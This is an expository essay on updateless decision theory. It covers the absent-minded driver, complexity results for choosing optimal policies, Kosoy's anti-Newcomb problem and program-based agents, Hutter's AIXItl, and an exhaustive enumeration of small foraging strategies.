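With one EXIT entry, for example, the driver gets 4 with probability 2/3 × 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3 × 2/3, so the expected payoff is 8/9 + 4/9 = 4/3.

If the other two entries are CONTINUE, changing the entry for the number 1 from CONTINUE to EXIT raises the expected payoff by 1/3. The same change lowers it by 1/3 if one of the others is EXIT, and by 1 if both are. Because the effect of the change depends on the other entries, the expected payoff cannot be a sum with one term per entry. Both assumptions behind the identity fail here. The entry for the number at X determines whether the driver sees a second number, and if he does, the entry for that number determines what continuing at X was worth.

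The three numbers play identical roles, so a driver who considers only the number in front of him, and reasons the same way about each, will either EXIT on all three and get 0 or CONTINUE on all three and get only 1. Like the two copies, he has to follow the same best map throughout. If he exits on each number because some best map exits on it, he leaves at the first junction every time and gets 0.

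It also matters that a new number is drawn at each junction. If both junctions showed the same number, the driver would do the same thing at both and could not get the 4 with any map. Always continuing would then be best.

The original debate about this problem was about a different difficulty. The driver seems to want to change his plan once he is on the road. Suppose he has planned to continue with probability 2/3. He always reaches X and reaches Y two thirds of the time, so at a junction he assigns probability 3/5 to being at X. If he then chooses a probability of continuing again, assuming it will apply at both junctions, his best choice is 1/3 instead of 2/3.

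Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the two stages differ but are not inconsistent. At a junction the driver decides only the turn in front of him, and his turn at the other junction still follows the plan. Exiting is then worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing from X leads to Y, which is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 under the plan, and continuing from Y is worth 1, so continuing is also worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. He therefore has no reason to depart from the plan. However, this calculation used the plan's figure of 2/3 to find both the probability of being at X and the value of reaching Y, so reasoning about one junction only confirmed a plan he had already worked out for both.

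### Hardness and how a problem is written down

With eight maps, the driver can try them all. For larger problems, complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no fast general method exists, even one that exploits their structure. The previous section's bound on hidden maps applied only to agents that test candidates and see their scores, but the results below also apply to an agent that reads the full description of its problem.

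Complexity theorists usually study yes-or-no questions, so they ask whether any policy reaches a given expected utility. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues point out in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering this question.

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description.
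- A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, so the solutions may themselves be exponentially long.

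A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything in it. Most researchers believe that P does not contain all of NP or PSPACE, but nobody has proved it. P provably does not contain all of NEXP.

Since these definitions measure running time against the length of the problem's description, describing the same problem differently can change its complexity class. According to *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, the difficulty of planning depends on how much of the state the agent observes, how compact the description is and what type of policy is allowed.

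#### One agent with partial information

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) studies an agent that acts over several rounds in an environment with finitely many states. The problem description consists of tables that list the probability of each change of state and the reward for each action. If the agent always sees the current state, the problem is P-complete, and backward induction solves it. If the agent receives only partial information about the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Bernstein and colleagues note that the PSPACE result assumes fewer rounds than states.

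Polynomial memory is enough, even though the table for a policy is exponentially long, because the identity means that an agent that remembers its observations can solve each history separately. A program can therefore follow one branch of the tree to the end, record its value, return to the last fork and reuse the memory for the next branch. This still takes exponential time, but the program only has to keep track of one path at a time. With ten binary rounds, that path is ten steps long, and the program never stores the policy's 1,023 entries.

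#### Teams that cannot communicate

This method fails when members of a team observe different things, because each member's best action depends on how the others would respond to observations that member cannot see. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, considered two agents who each make one observation and one decision. The problem description lists the probability of each pair of observations and the cost of each pair of decisions given those observations. Finding the best pair of maps is NP-hard even if each agent has only two possible decisions and every cost is 0 or 1. If the agents shared their observations, they could choose the best pair of decisions directly from the listed costs.

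Suppose we extend the two-copies problem to five numbers in a ring. Someone picks two neighbouring numbers at random, gives one to each copy of an agent, and pays each copy $10 if one returns A and the other returns B. No map can alternate all the way round a ring of five, so at least one neighbouring pair must get the same output, and the best maps earn an expected $8 per copy. With an arbitrary list of pairs in place of the ring, the agent has to divide the numbers into two groups so that as many pairs as possible are split between them. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. UDT1.1 therefore requires solving an NP-hard problem even in a game with two outputs and a complete list of possible inputs.

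Finding out whether some map wins every time is much easier. The agent can write A for one number, B for everything paired with it, A for everything paired with those, and so on until it finishes or reaches a contradiction. This agrees with *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, in which Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that deciding whether two agents who cannot communicate can always make compatible decisions takes polynomial time if each has two options, but is NP-complete once one of them has three.

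Some kinds of structure make the search for the best pair of maps manageable. Tsitsiklis and Athans discuss two sensors that each send one bit to a central station, which must decide between two hypotheses. A sensor with N possible measurements has 2^N maps. If the two measurements are independent given the true hypothesis, each sensor can decide optimally by comparing the strength of its evidence with a threshold, and there are only N + 1 such rules. Without independence, thresholds may not be enough, and the problem is NP-complete. Tsitsiklis and Athans also found a fast method for checking whether compatible decisions are always possible when both agents measure the same quantity with a small, bounded error. Each agent can then rule out all but a few of the other's observations.

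When a team acts over many rounds, the description of the problem can be far shorter than the policies. Bernstein and colleagues wrote the problem as tables over states, with fewer rounds than states, and proved that it is NEXP-complete even for two agents. Their proof uses a tiling puzzle with an n-by-n board, square tiles of several types, and rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other. The question is whether tiles can fill the board without breaking the rules, starting with a given type in the corner. Because n is written in binary, twenty digits are enough to describe a board with about 10^12 squares.

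Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) turn this puzzle into a game in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a shorter paper with the same title. The environment chooses two squares at random, one bit at a time, and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile type for its square. If the squares are the same, the types must match. If the first square is the corner, its type must be the required one, and if the squares are neighbours, their types must be allowed next to each other. The agents receive 0 if they pass these checks and −1 otherwise. Their expected reward is 0 only if they would pass for every pair of squares, which means that they share one correct tiling of the whole board.

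The environment stores only how the two squares are related, not the board itself, so its tables stay small. But each agent's policy needs an entry for every square.

This game can be turned into a decision problem for UDT1.1 with almost no changes. Two copies of one agent replace the agents, and each copy receives a square as its input. An input-output map is then a tiling, and a map with an expected utility of 0 exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The world-program fits on a few pages even when the board has 10^12 squares. Choosing the best map for a short world-program is therefore NEXP-hard, and no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every such program. If NEXP is larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as most researchers believe, even exponential time is not enough.

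*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the step from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state. A single agent can summarise its history as a probability for each state, but the members of a team have different histories and so different probabilities. A channel that made every observation public would turn the team's problem back into a single agent's. Allowing messages is not enough in general. Goldman and Zilberstein's *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) examined more restricted classes of team problem, and in those communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged. In counterfactual mugging no such channel is possible, because the coin lands only one way and the agent that sees tails has no counterpart on heads to talk to.

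#### One agent that forgets

The driver belongs to a third group of problems, in which a single agent loses information. Researchers usually write such a problem as a complete game tree, which lists every possible sequence of moves. The tree grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so an algorithm can take a long time and still count as polynomial in the size of the tree. According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023), Koller and Megiddo showed in 1992 that an agent with perfect memory can find its best strategy in polynomial time by this measure, and also gave an early proof that the problem is NP-hard for agents that forget.

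The agent's expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities of its actions, like the driver's 4p − 3p². Tewolde and colleagues show that, conversely, one can build a game whose expected payoff is any given polynomial. Maximising polynomials is hard, so playing these games well is hard too. Deciding whether a strategy can reach a target payoff is NP-hard, even in a tree three moves deep where the agent cannot tell any of its decision points apart.

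That last result should be applied to UDT1.1 with care, because an agent that cannot tell any of its decision points apart has only one input, and so only as many deterministic maps as there are outputs. What is hard is choosing the best probabilities. Tewolde and colleagues also prove NP-hardness for agents that never face the same input twice in one play, with two actions per input in trees four moves deep, or three actions in trees three moves deep. In these games the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities for each input, so some deterministic map is always optimal. These results therefore apply directly to the search that UDT1.1 requires.

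The problem remains hard even if an approximate answer is enough. Gimbert and colleagues showed in 2020 that the exact question is complete for the existential theory of the reals, a class that lies between NP and PSPACE and covers questions about whether polynomial equations and inequalities have real solutions. A table of known results in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the approximate question as NP-complete. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that this holds for any fixed margin of error below one eighth. They also tried Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best answer if it finishes, but it finished only on tiny problems. For their 61 test problems, they instead used methods that look for strategies that no small change improves.

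### What this means for UDT1.1

A fast method for computing only the entry for the input an agent has received is about as unlikely as a fast method for computing the whole map. Suppose such a method always returned the right entry of one fixed best map. In the game with pairs of numbers, the agent could run it once for each number and quickly assemble the whole map, which would solve an NP-hard problem. In the tiling game, the same approach would fill the board in exponential time, so every problem in NEXP could be solved in exponential time.

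UDT1 has the same difficulty. It evaluates only |Y| outputs, but it relies on M to estimate what each output implies about the agent's other outputs. If M were good enough to make every output match a single best map, running UDT1 on each input in turn would solve the same hard problems, so M would have to do the hard computation. The hardness comes from the goal of achieving the highest expected utility in every such problem, so any decision theory with that goal faces it.

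The results do not show that an agent has to check every map. For the problems that are NP-hard or PSPACE-complete, nobody has even proved that polynomial time is insufficient. The shorter paper on teams calls doubly exponential time "most likely" necessary in the worst case, which is not a proof.

The hardness results also concern the worst case. Tsitsiklis and Athans acknowledged that average performance may matter more in practice, though it is difficult to analyse. An agent may never face a problem that encodes a tiling puzzle. Goldman and Zilberstein found classes of team problem whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to P, including some with independent observations and a shared goal. They gave polynomial-time algorithms for two of these classes. If an agent can show that the expected utility of its maps is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, it can solve each input on its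 own, however hard the general problem is in the worst case.

Another response is to consider only policies with short descriptions, as *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* does for agents with partial information. Calculating the expected reward of one such policy is complete for PP, the class of problems that amount to deciding whether most of a computer's possible random runs end in "yes". Finding the best short policy is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could guess a solution and had instant answers to PP questions. Short policies remove the need to write down an exponentially long table, but finding the best one is still hard, and even evaluating a single candidate may be hard.

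## Replacing tables with programs

If an agent compares short programs instead of maps, its list of candidates no longer grows with the number of inputs. Vanessa Kosoy proposed this change on LessWrong, under the name Squark, in *Identity and quining in UDT*. Her main aim was to fix a different fault in UDT, in how an agent identifies itself in the world. Her fix already had the agent choose among programs of one kind, and she then allowed programs of every kind because of the size of lookup tables.

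### The anti-Newcomb problem

A UDT agent treats its choice as settling the behaviour of everything that runs its source code. Kosoy's anti-Newcomb problem puts a UDT agent at a disadvantage for this. Omega, the predictor, offers the usual two boxes. Without examining the player, she simulates a UDT agent in the player's place and puts $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent takes only B.

To a UDT agent this looks the same as Newcomb's problem, because the simulation runs the agent's code. It takes only B and gets $1,000,000. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, since B is full for this agent too: Omega simulated a UDT agent rather than the player. A UDT agent that knew in advance that it would face this problem would rewrite itself into one that takes both boxes. Kosoy concludes that UDT is not reflectively consistent, meaning that a UDT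 agent would not always choose to keep using UDT. She does not take this as an argument for causal decision theory, which still does badly in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

Kosoy argues that source code is too little information for an agent to identify itself by. A programmer who builds an agent knows where it is, such as inside a certain robot, and has no reason to let it regard itself as something else that happens to have the same code. Kosoy therefore identifies the agent by its origin. A precursor is a program or programmer that writes an agent, and the successor is the agent it writes. An agent that rewrites itself is the precursor of its next version. The successor should act as its precursor would have wanted when deciding what to write. In the anti-Newcomb problem, nothing the precursor writes can affect Omega's simulation, so it should write a successor that takes both boxes.

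### From maps to programs in four equations

Let P be the precursor, a program that takes no input and outputs the text of the successor, A. Then P() is the successor's program, and P()(j) is its output on input j. Let U be a program for the universe that outputs a utility. E[U() | S] is the utility the agent expects if it supposes that S is true. This expectation reflects the agent's logical uncertainty about what U will output.

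Kosoy's starting point is UDT with a choice of whole maps:

(1) A(x) = f\*(x), where f\* is the map f that maximises E[U() | A(j) = f(j) for every input j].

A appears in its own definition, which quining makes possible. The simplest way to bring in the precursor is to replace A inside the brackets with the precursor's output:

(2) A(x) = f\*(x), where f\* is the map f that maximises E[U() | P()(j) = f(j) for every input j].

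The agent no longer needs its own source code, which suits agents that cannot read theirs, as humans apparently cannot. It also takes both boxes when Omega simulates a UDT agent. If Omega instead simulates an agent that uses equation (2), a successor that uses the same equation should still take both boxes by Kosoy's standard, but it may not. If the successor has enough computing power to estimate the expected utility carefully, it may suspect that P's output is an agent reasoning by equation (2). Supposing that this output takes only B then makes it more likely that equation (2) leads to taking only B, and therefore that Omega has filled the box.

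A weak suspicion is enough. Let q be the probability that B is full if the agent supposes that P's output takes only B, and r the probability if it supposes that P's output takes both. Taking only B is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000r + 1,000, so the agent takes only B whenever q exceeds r by more than a tenth of a percentage point. (If Omega runs P itself and simulates the result, the problem really is Newcomb's, and taking only B is correct.)

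Equation (2) lets this link in because it specifies only which map the successor computes, and an agent that reasons by equation (2) could compute that map. Kosoy's remedy is to specify the program too. Writing LUT(f) for the lookup table that stores the map f, she has

(3) A(x) = f\*(x), where f\* is the map f that maximises E[U() | P() = LUT(f)].

A table does no reasoning, so supposing that the precursor wrote one with the entry "only B" gives the agent no information about what an equation would recommend inside Omega's simulation. The agent therefore takes both boxes.

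Equation (3) already makes the agent choose a program, although the program must be a table. That restriction brings the table's size into the problem. With 100-pixel pictures as inputs, the agent would have to suppose that its precursor had fitted 10^30 bits into the robot. Kosoy's next equation allows any program π that takes the agent's inputs and returns outputs:

(4) A(x) = π\*(x), where π\* is the program π that maximises E[U() | P() = π].

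The agent finds the best program and runs it on the input it has received. The best program might be the one that equation (4) itself describes, so Kosoy added a time limit in equation (4′) to stop the search from looping forever.

Equation (4) should also preserve the improvement made in equation (3). Omega's simulation is a fixed calculation, so supposing that the precursor wrote one text rather than another should not change the simulation's result. A short program that always takes both boxes then does at least as well as every other candidate.

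One commenter worried that agents that identify themselves by origin would no longer cooperate with copies of themselves, since quining lets a UDT agent recognise those copies. Kosoy replied that two successors with matching precursors would still cooperate, because any assumption about what one precursor wrote also determines what the other wrote. If a copy exists only by coincidence, she thinks the precursor has no reason to want cooperation with it. She added that a successor using the time-limited equation could cooperate with an ordinary UDT agent by choosing a UDT agent as π. Her other equations did not seem to allow this, so she considered this ability a good argument for choosing programs, separate from the argument about the size of tables.

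If the precursor is a human programmer, she can hardly write a formal model of herself into the agent. For that case, Kosoy planned to replace P with an average over all computable theories of physics that contain a specification of the agent's hardware.

### Can Omega do this to any theory?

A commenter called Manfred objected that Omega can use the same trick against every decision algorithm, including XDT, Kosoy's name for whatever the correct decision theory turns out to be. Omega can simulate an XDT agent as easily as a UDT agent, so Manfred thought it fruitless to demand that a good algorithm never lose.

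Kosoy replied that XDT doesn't lose this game. An XDT agent takes both boxes, finds B empty and leaves with $1,000. Any other agent facing the same boxes would also find B empty, so nobody gets more. Manfred asked why the XDT agent wouldn't take only B, since its decision controls Omega's simulation and a million is more than a thousand. Kosoy answered that the precursor can't change what XDT does, because that is a mathematical fact. Given that XDT takes both boxes, he argued, from the precursor's point of view building an XDT agent is no worse than building anything else.

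Kosoy and Manfred were using different standards of correctness. Kosoy calls an algorithm correct if no precursor could gain by building a different one. If XDT took only B, every player would find the million, but a precursor could then get an extra $1,000 by building an agent that takes both boxes, so XDT would fail her test. Manfred compared the possible versions of XDT and preferred the one that gets the million. Kosoy's argument resembles the causal decision theorist's, which also treats the contents of B as settled. But in Newcomb's problem agents of a different kind do get the million, whereas in this game no agent gets it once XDT takes both boxes.

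Another commenter, KnaveOfAllTrades, gave a cruder example, in which a proton beam destroys any computer that starts to run a certain algorithm. Kosoy excluded this case because it isn't decision-determined, since the payoff depends on how the agent computes its outputs and not only on what it outputs or would output. She agreed that no theory can be best for every problem, but hoped that one could be best for all problems in a reasonable class.

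She also found a decision-determined version of the objection. The agent picks one of k options, and Omega penalises it if XDT would have picked the same one. Omega therefore always penalises a deterministic XDT agent and never penalises an agent that picks a different option. Kosoy answered that XDT should choose at random, with equal probabilities. Every agent then has a 1/k chance of matching it, so no agent does better than XDT.

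A third commenter, V_V, pointed out that Omega could also predict probabilities. In the hardest case, Omega runs many copies of the agent, measures how often they pick each option, does the same for XDT, and penalises the agent if the frequencies are close. Kosoy's solution needs random bits that the agent shares with all its copies but Omega cannot see, like a password the precursor hands over before Omega makes the copies. She answered the complaint that this defeats the purpose of having a predictor by saying that the remaining problems still include Newcomb's and are far more varied than those causal decision theory can handle. This is narrower than a claim to be best for all decision-determined problems, because it excludes those where Omega can read everything the agent knows.

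### Expectations without a definition

Benja Fallenstein criticised Kosoy's method more generally because it used expectations that suppose a logical statement is true without defining exactly what this means. Kosoy could therefore argue about what her agents would do but could not prove it. Fallenstein recommended small models with fully specified mathematics, which make it easier to notice hidden assumptions, such as the assumption that a problem depends only on the map an agent computes. Kosoy agreed and said she hoped to define logical uncertainty using complexity theory.

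The gap affects equation (4) because the precursor writes one particular program, so the statement P() = π is mathematically false for every other candidate. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments needs an account of such conditionals. They discuss one attempt based on graphical models and another based on proof search.

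Wei Dai sharpened the problem by pointing out that a successor with more computing power than its precursor could run P and learn what it wrote. The successor would then have to work out what follows from statements it knows to be false, which Dai had hoped a decision theory could avoid. Kosoy suggested calculating the expectation with only as much computing power as the precursor had, since the precursor cannot simulate itself. The successor could use its extra power to compare more candidates. This would keep the successor from knowing what P wrote, but the definition would still be missing.

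### Counting programs

However one defines their value, it is easy to say how many candidates equation (4) has if programs have at most l bits. There are 2^k different texts of exactly k bits, so the number of texts with at most l bits, including the empty one, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^l = 2^(l+1) − 1.

The number of programs up to a given length does not depend on the number of inputs. There are about 2.1 billion texts of at most 30 bits, whether the frost machine's camera has 100 pixels or a million. Programs can also handle infinitely many inputs. A list of all finite texts in order of length contains every program, whereas no list can contain every map from infinitely many inputs.

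The agent saves effort only if the length limit l is well below the length of a table. The frost machine's table has 60 bits, so there are 2^60 maps. There are 2^60 − 1 texts shorter than 60 bits, so a limit of 59 bits would save almost nothing.

A tighter limit on program length greatly reduces the search but excludes almost every map. For example, there are 1,024 possible 10-bit inputs, so there are 2^1024 maps from those inputs to a single bit. Each program computes at most one map, so programs of at most 1,000 bits compute fewer than 2^1001 maps. That is less than 2^1001/2^1024 = 2^−23 of the total, or fewer than one map in eight million, even though the limit is only 24 bits shorter than a table. This holds for any programming language, because the argument depends only on the number of possible program texts.

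This count ignores running time, and a short program can run for a very long time. Circuit size is a stricter measure. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines one or two bits into a new bit. Because a circuit uses every gate once for each input, its size limits both how much it stores and how much it computes. Claude Shannon studied the design of such networks in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). Beame and Sabharwal, in *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy* (2004), state his theorem that most maps from n bits to one bit need at least about 2^n/n gates. They add that Lupanov proved in 1965 that no map needs many more.

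Most maps need about 2^n/n gates because there are too few smaller circuits to cover them. Describing a circuit with S gates means listing the two sources of each gate, which takes about 2S × log₂S bits. Half of those bits only record how the gates are numbered, so there are about 2^(S × log₂S) different circuits. There are 2^(2^n) maps, so for most of them to have a circuit, S × log₂S must be about 2^n, which makes S about 2^n/n. For 100-pixel pictures, that is about 10^28 gates.

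Maps that people have a reason to compute can need far fewer gates. One example is the map that outputs whether the number of white pixels is a multiple of four. Zwick (1991), in *A 4n Lower Bound on the Combinational Complexity of Certain Symmetric Boolean Functions*, showed that for n pixels this takes between about 4n and 5n gates of a standard kind, or roughly 400 to 500 for the 100-pixel picture.

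Most maps have no short program, but an agent needs only one good map, and the best map has a short program if the world has a short description. Suppose the world-program has w bits, always finishes and gives the agent finitely many inputs. A program can go through every map in order, run the world-program with each, keep the best one and return its entry for the input received. This program consists of the w bits of the world-program and fixed instructions for the search, so it is only slightly longer than the description of the world. In the hidden-map problem, the best map has no short program if the predictor's list is random, but then the world has no short description either, because its description has to include the list.

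### Length against running time

This search program is short, but with 10-bit inputs it goes through 2^1024 maps before answering. A table answers almost at once but takes over a thousand bits to store. Limiting only length therefore favours slow searches, while limiting only time favours tables.

One common compromise adds the length of a program in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time. An agent that runs every l-bit string for t steps takes t × 2^l steps in total, and the base-2 logarithm of that total is l + log₂t. Allowing one more bit therefore doubles the total, just as doubling the time limit does.

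By this measure, a table and an exhaustive search for it score about the same. The frost machine's 60-bit table takes only a few steps to use. A program that searches through 2^60 maps is much shorter than the table, but the logarithm of its running time is at least 60. The rule that covers the plants when the temperature is below three degrees scores better than both because it is short and fast. An agent gains most from choosing among programs when such a rule exists, and limiting both program length and running time lets the agent search for one.

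A proof can sometimes replace a slow calculation. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) gives the example of the digits of π, which both short, slow programs and longer, faster ones can compute. An agent that can prove that two such programs give the same digits can run the fast one to learn what the slow one would have returned.

### Programs that never finish

A lookup table always produces an answer, but a program may run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can detect every such case. Suppose that a program H could always determine whether a given program halts on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H answers yes and halts if H answers no. When D is given its own text, it therefore halts exactly when H answers that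 it doesn't, so H must sometimes be wrong.

An agent that works through equation (4) without a time limit may therefore get stuck on a candidate and never know whether to keep waiting. If it stops each candidate after T steps and uses a default output for any that haven't finished, every text computes some map. But the agent then can't use any good program that needs more than T steps.

Many programs compute the same map, and an agent would save work by keeping only one program for each map, but there is no general method for this either. Take any program R and write a second program that, on input n, runs R for n steps and returns 1 if R has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This second program always halts, and it computes the same map as a program that always returns 0 if and only if R never halts. A general test for whether two programs compute the same map would therefore also settle whether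 R halts. Hutter faced the same difficulty in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. He wanted to give each function a probability by adding up a weight for every program that computes it, but no program can determine in general which programs those are. He instead counted the programs that agree with the values observed so far, which an agent can at least approximate.

If there are finitely many inputs and every program halts, the agent can check whether two programs compute the same map by running both on every input. For black-and-white pictures with 100 pixels, that takes 2^100 runs of each program, which is the number the agent hoped to avoid.

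There may also be no best program. In the stopping problem, stopping later is always better, and a longer program can always wait longer. If program length is limited, there are only finitely many programs, so a best one exists, but no general method can find it. The best program here is the one that runs longest before halting. If the agent knew how many steps that program took, it could run any other program within the length limit for the same number of steps and conclude that a program still running would never halt. This would solve the halting problem, which no general method can do. If running time is also limited, the agent can find the best program by running them all.

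### AIXItl

Hutter's AIXItl is a search of this kind. Unlike AIXI, which needs unlimited computing power, AIXItl is computable, and Hutter designed it to match every program that has at most l bits and uses at most t steps per action. Its central idea, already described in Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), is to run all 2^l programs in every round and use the best output.

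It is difficult to decide which program's output is best. The natural measure is the program's expected future reward under AIXI's weighting of environments. No program can compute this value exactly, so each candidate must also output an estimate of it. A bad program's estimate could be far too high, so AIXItl admits a program only if there is a formal proof that it never overestimates.

1. Before it acts, it generates every string of a chosen length, l_P bits, and checks whether the string is a valid proof that some program never overestimates its reward. It keeps the programs that have such proofs.
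2. It discards any program longer than l bits.
3. It alters the others so that a program still running after t steps in any round stops, claims a reward of 0 and gives an arbitrary output.
4. In each round, it runs all the remaining programs on the history so far, acts on the output of the one that claims the highest reward, and receives the next input.

Each round takes time of order t × 2^l. This does not depend on the number of possible inputs, but the factor 2^l is still enormous. If t is a million steps and the computer carries out a billion steps per second, each action takes about 12 days with programs of up to 30 bits and about 4 × 10^19 years with programs of up to 100 bits. The preparation takes time of order l_P² × 2^l_P. Hutter expects this to take far longer than any reasonable number of rounds, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

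His theorem compares AIXItl only with programs that stay within the limits on length and time and have a proof, of at most l_P bits, that they never overestimate their expected reward. In every round, and after every possible history, AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as any of theirs. Since the estimates are never too high, a high one guarantees good prospects. But a program that acts brilliantly and has a low provable estimate will lose to a mediocre program with a higher one. Other programs are excluded, even though their estimates are sound, because the proof is too long or doesn't exist.

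Hutter also notes that a program may have to continue a strategy that another program started. This is awkward in the middle of a chess game, though changing players between games is easy. He doubts that complex programs could produce good outputs without any justification, but accepts that the justification might not translate into a provable reward.

Hutter chose this design over a simpler one, which limits the length and running time of the agent's models of the environment but does not change the planning method. The simpler agent can outperform any brute-force planner that uses a model within those limits. Hutter points out that this advantage means little in chess, where a brute-force player with a reasonable amount of time plays very badly.

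AIXItl avoids several of the problems with equation (4). It cuts off programs that take too long, and duplicate programs only waste time. It uses a proved bound on reward instead of Kosoy's undefined expectation. This is possible partly because its environments are simpler. They receive the agent's actions and return inputs without examining its program, so the definition of reward doesn't have to account for an Omega who simulates the player.

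### A quarter of a million foraging programs

Exhaustive search over programs is practical on a much smaller scale. In *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions* (*Science Advances*, 2024), Ma and Hermundstad listed every small program of a certain type for a task used with humans, monkeys, rodents and flies. An animal repeatedly chooses between two ports, each of which either gives a reward or does not. One port is more likely to give a reward, and at each step there is a 5 per cent chance that it becomes the less likely one. In the version they analysed, the reward probabilities are 0.55 and 0.05.

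With unlimited memory, the best strategy is to track the exact probability that each port is the better one and visit the more likely port. This takes infinitely many internal states. Ma and Hermundstad considered programs with M states. Each state specifies which port to visit and which state comes next, depending on whether the visit is rewarded. The smallest useful program has two states. It returns to a port after a reward and switches after a failure, a strategy known as win-stay, lose-go.

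There are 2^M ways to assign ports to the states and M^(2M) ways to draw the arrows. Many of the diagrams describe the same program with the states reordered, the two ports exchanged, or states that could merge without changing the behaviour. Ma and Hermundstad removed these duplicates, along with programs that get trapped in some of their states or cycle without settling.

| States | Diagrams | Distinct programs |
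|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 5 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 124 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 | 4,979 |
| 5 | 312,500,000 | 263,428 |

These programs have finitely many states and no other memory, so one can decide whether two of them behave alike and so recognise duplicates. The programs also act at every step, so none can get stuck in a calculation.

Of the 268,536 distinct programs, 4,230 (1.6 per cent) earned more than win-stay, lose-go. Only 58 of these worked like a coarse version of the best unlimited strategy, with states that stand for growing confidence in one port or the other. The others had structures that Ma and Hermundstad would not have arrived at by simplifying that strategy. This is some evidence that an agent with little memory should search among small programs directly, and not only compress the best unlimited strategy. But Ma and Hermundstad counted a program as good if it beat win-stay, lose-go,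 and they chose task settings in which the unlimited strategy earned much more than that rule. When the better port changes more often, win-stay, lose-go does nearly as well as the unlimited strategy, and few programs beat it.

About 29 bits are enough to pick out one of the 312,500,000 five-state diagrams, and the program can then forage for any number of rounds. A table that lists an action for every history of rewards and failures over ten rounds needs 1,023 bits. Still, the number of programs grows quickly as states are added. There are about 1.4 × 10^11 diagrams with six states and 8.7 × 10^13 with seven, at which point Ma and Hermundstad judged a complete enumeration infeasible.

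For larger spaces they designed an evolutionary search. It starts from two programs, makes every possible change to one arrow or one state's port, and also tries programs with one extra state. It keeps all the new programs and develops the best ones further in the next generation. After 16 generations it had found a large majority of the good programs while examining a small fraction of the whole space. The search worked because a single change to a good program usually produces another good program, a structure that the hidden-map problem lacks.

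The ports in this task respond only to the animal's visits, so two programs that make the same visits after the same rewards earn the same amount, even if their texts differ. Ma and Hermundstad could therefore discard one of them.

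## Environments that respond to the program and not only to its outputs

Two programs that compute the same input-output map can earn different payoffs if something in the environment reads their code, runs them or times them. This gives an agent a reason to choose among programs instead of maps, whatever the size of the lookup tables. An agent that compared only maps would miss the difference in payoff, even if comparing every map took no computation.

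### Decision-determined problems

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) describes a decision problem as a mechanism that computes, step by step, what each agent gets. A problem is decision-determined if its mechanism refers to no property of the agent except what it chooses, or is disposed to choose, in the decisions it faces. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined because its mechanism refers only to the agent's choice, once when the predictor fills box B and once when the agent takes the boxes. In the narrower class of action-determined problems, the mechanism may refer only to acts the agent has already performed. Yudkowsky argues that no agent can outperform a causal decision theorist on action-determined problems. On decision-determined problems, no agent can outperform one that knows how choices lead to outcomes and picks the best choice.

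The definition is about mechanisms because track records can mislead. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. People with a certain gene would be ill for only a day after taking B, but by chance none of them has taken it. Every agent who made the same choice got the same result, even though the outcome also depends on the gene.

Small changes to a problem can affect whether it is decision-determined. In a footnote to his original paper, Nozick specified that the predictor leaves box B empty if she predicts that the agent will decide by tossing a coin. An agent that takes only B after a coin toss then does worse than one that takes only B after reflection, so Newcomb's problem as first published is not decision-determined. Yudkowsky points out that a problem also fails to be decision-determined if the outcome depends on when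 the agent decides, because the same choice could then lead to different outcomes at different times.

His definition covers only decisions the agent actually faces. Kosoy uses the term more broadly, letting the payoff also depend on what the agent would have done with other inputs, as in counterfactual mugging. In this sense, a problem is decision-determined if the payoff depends on nothing about the agent except its input-output map.

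The proton beam from the previous section, which destroys any computer that starts to run a certain algorithm, fails this test. If the beam is triggered by the algorithm's exact text, adding an instruction that does nothing saves the computer and leaves the input-output map unchanged. An agent that compares maps cannot distinguish the two texts, but a precursor that compares programs can write the one that survives. This doesn't help a program that is already running with the forbidden text, and no program is safe everywhere, since someone could build a beam for any text. The commenter who proposed the beam in *Identity and quining in UDT* similarly concluded that failure in some world counts against a decision process only if another process does not fail in an analogous way.

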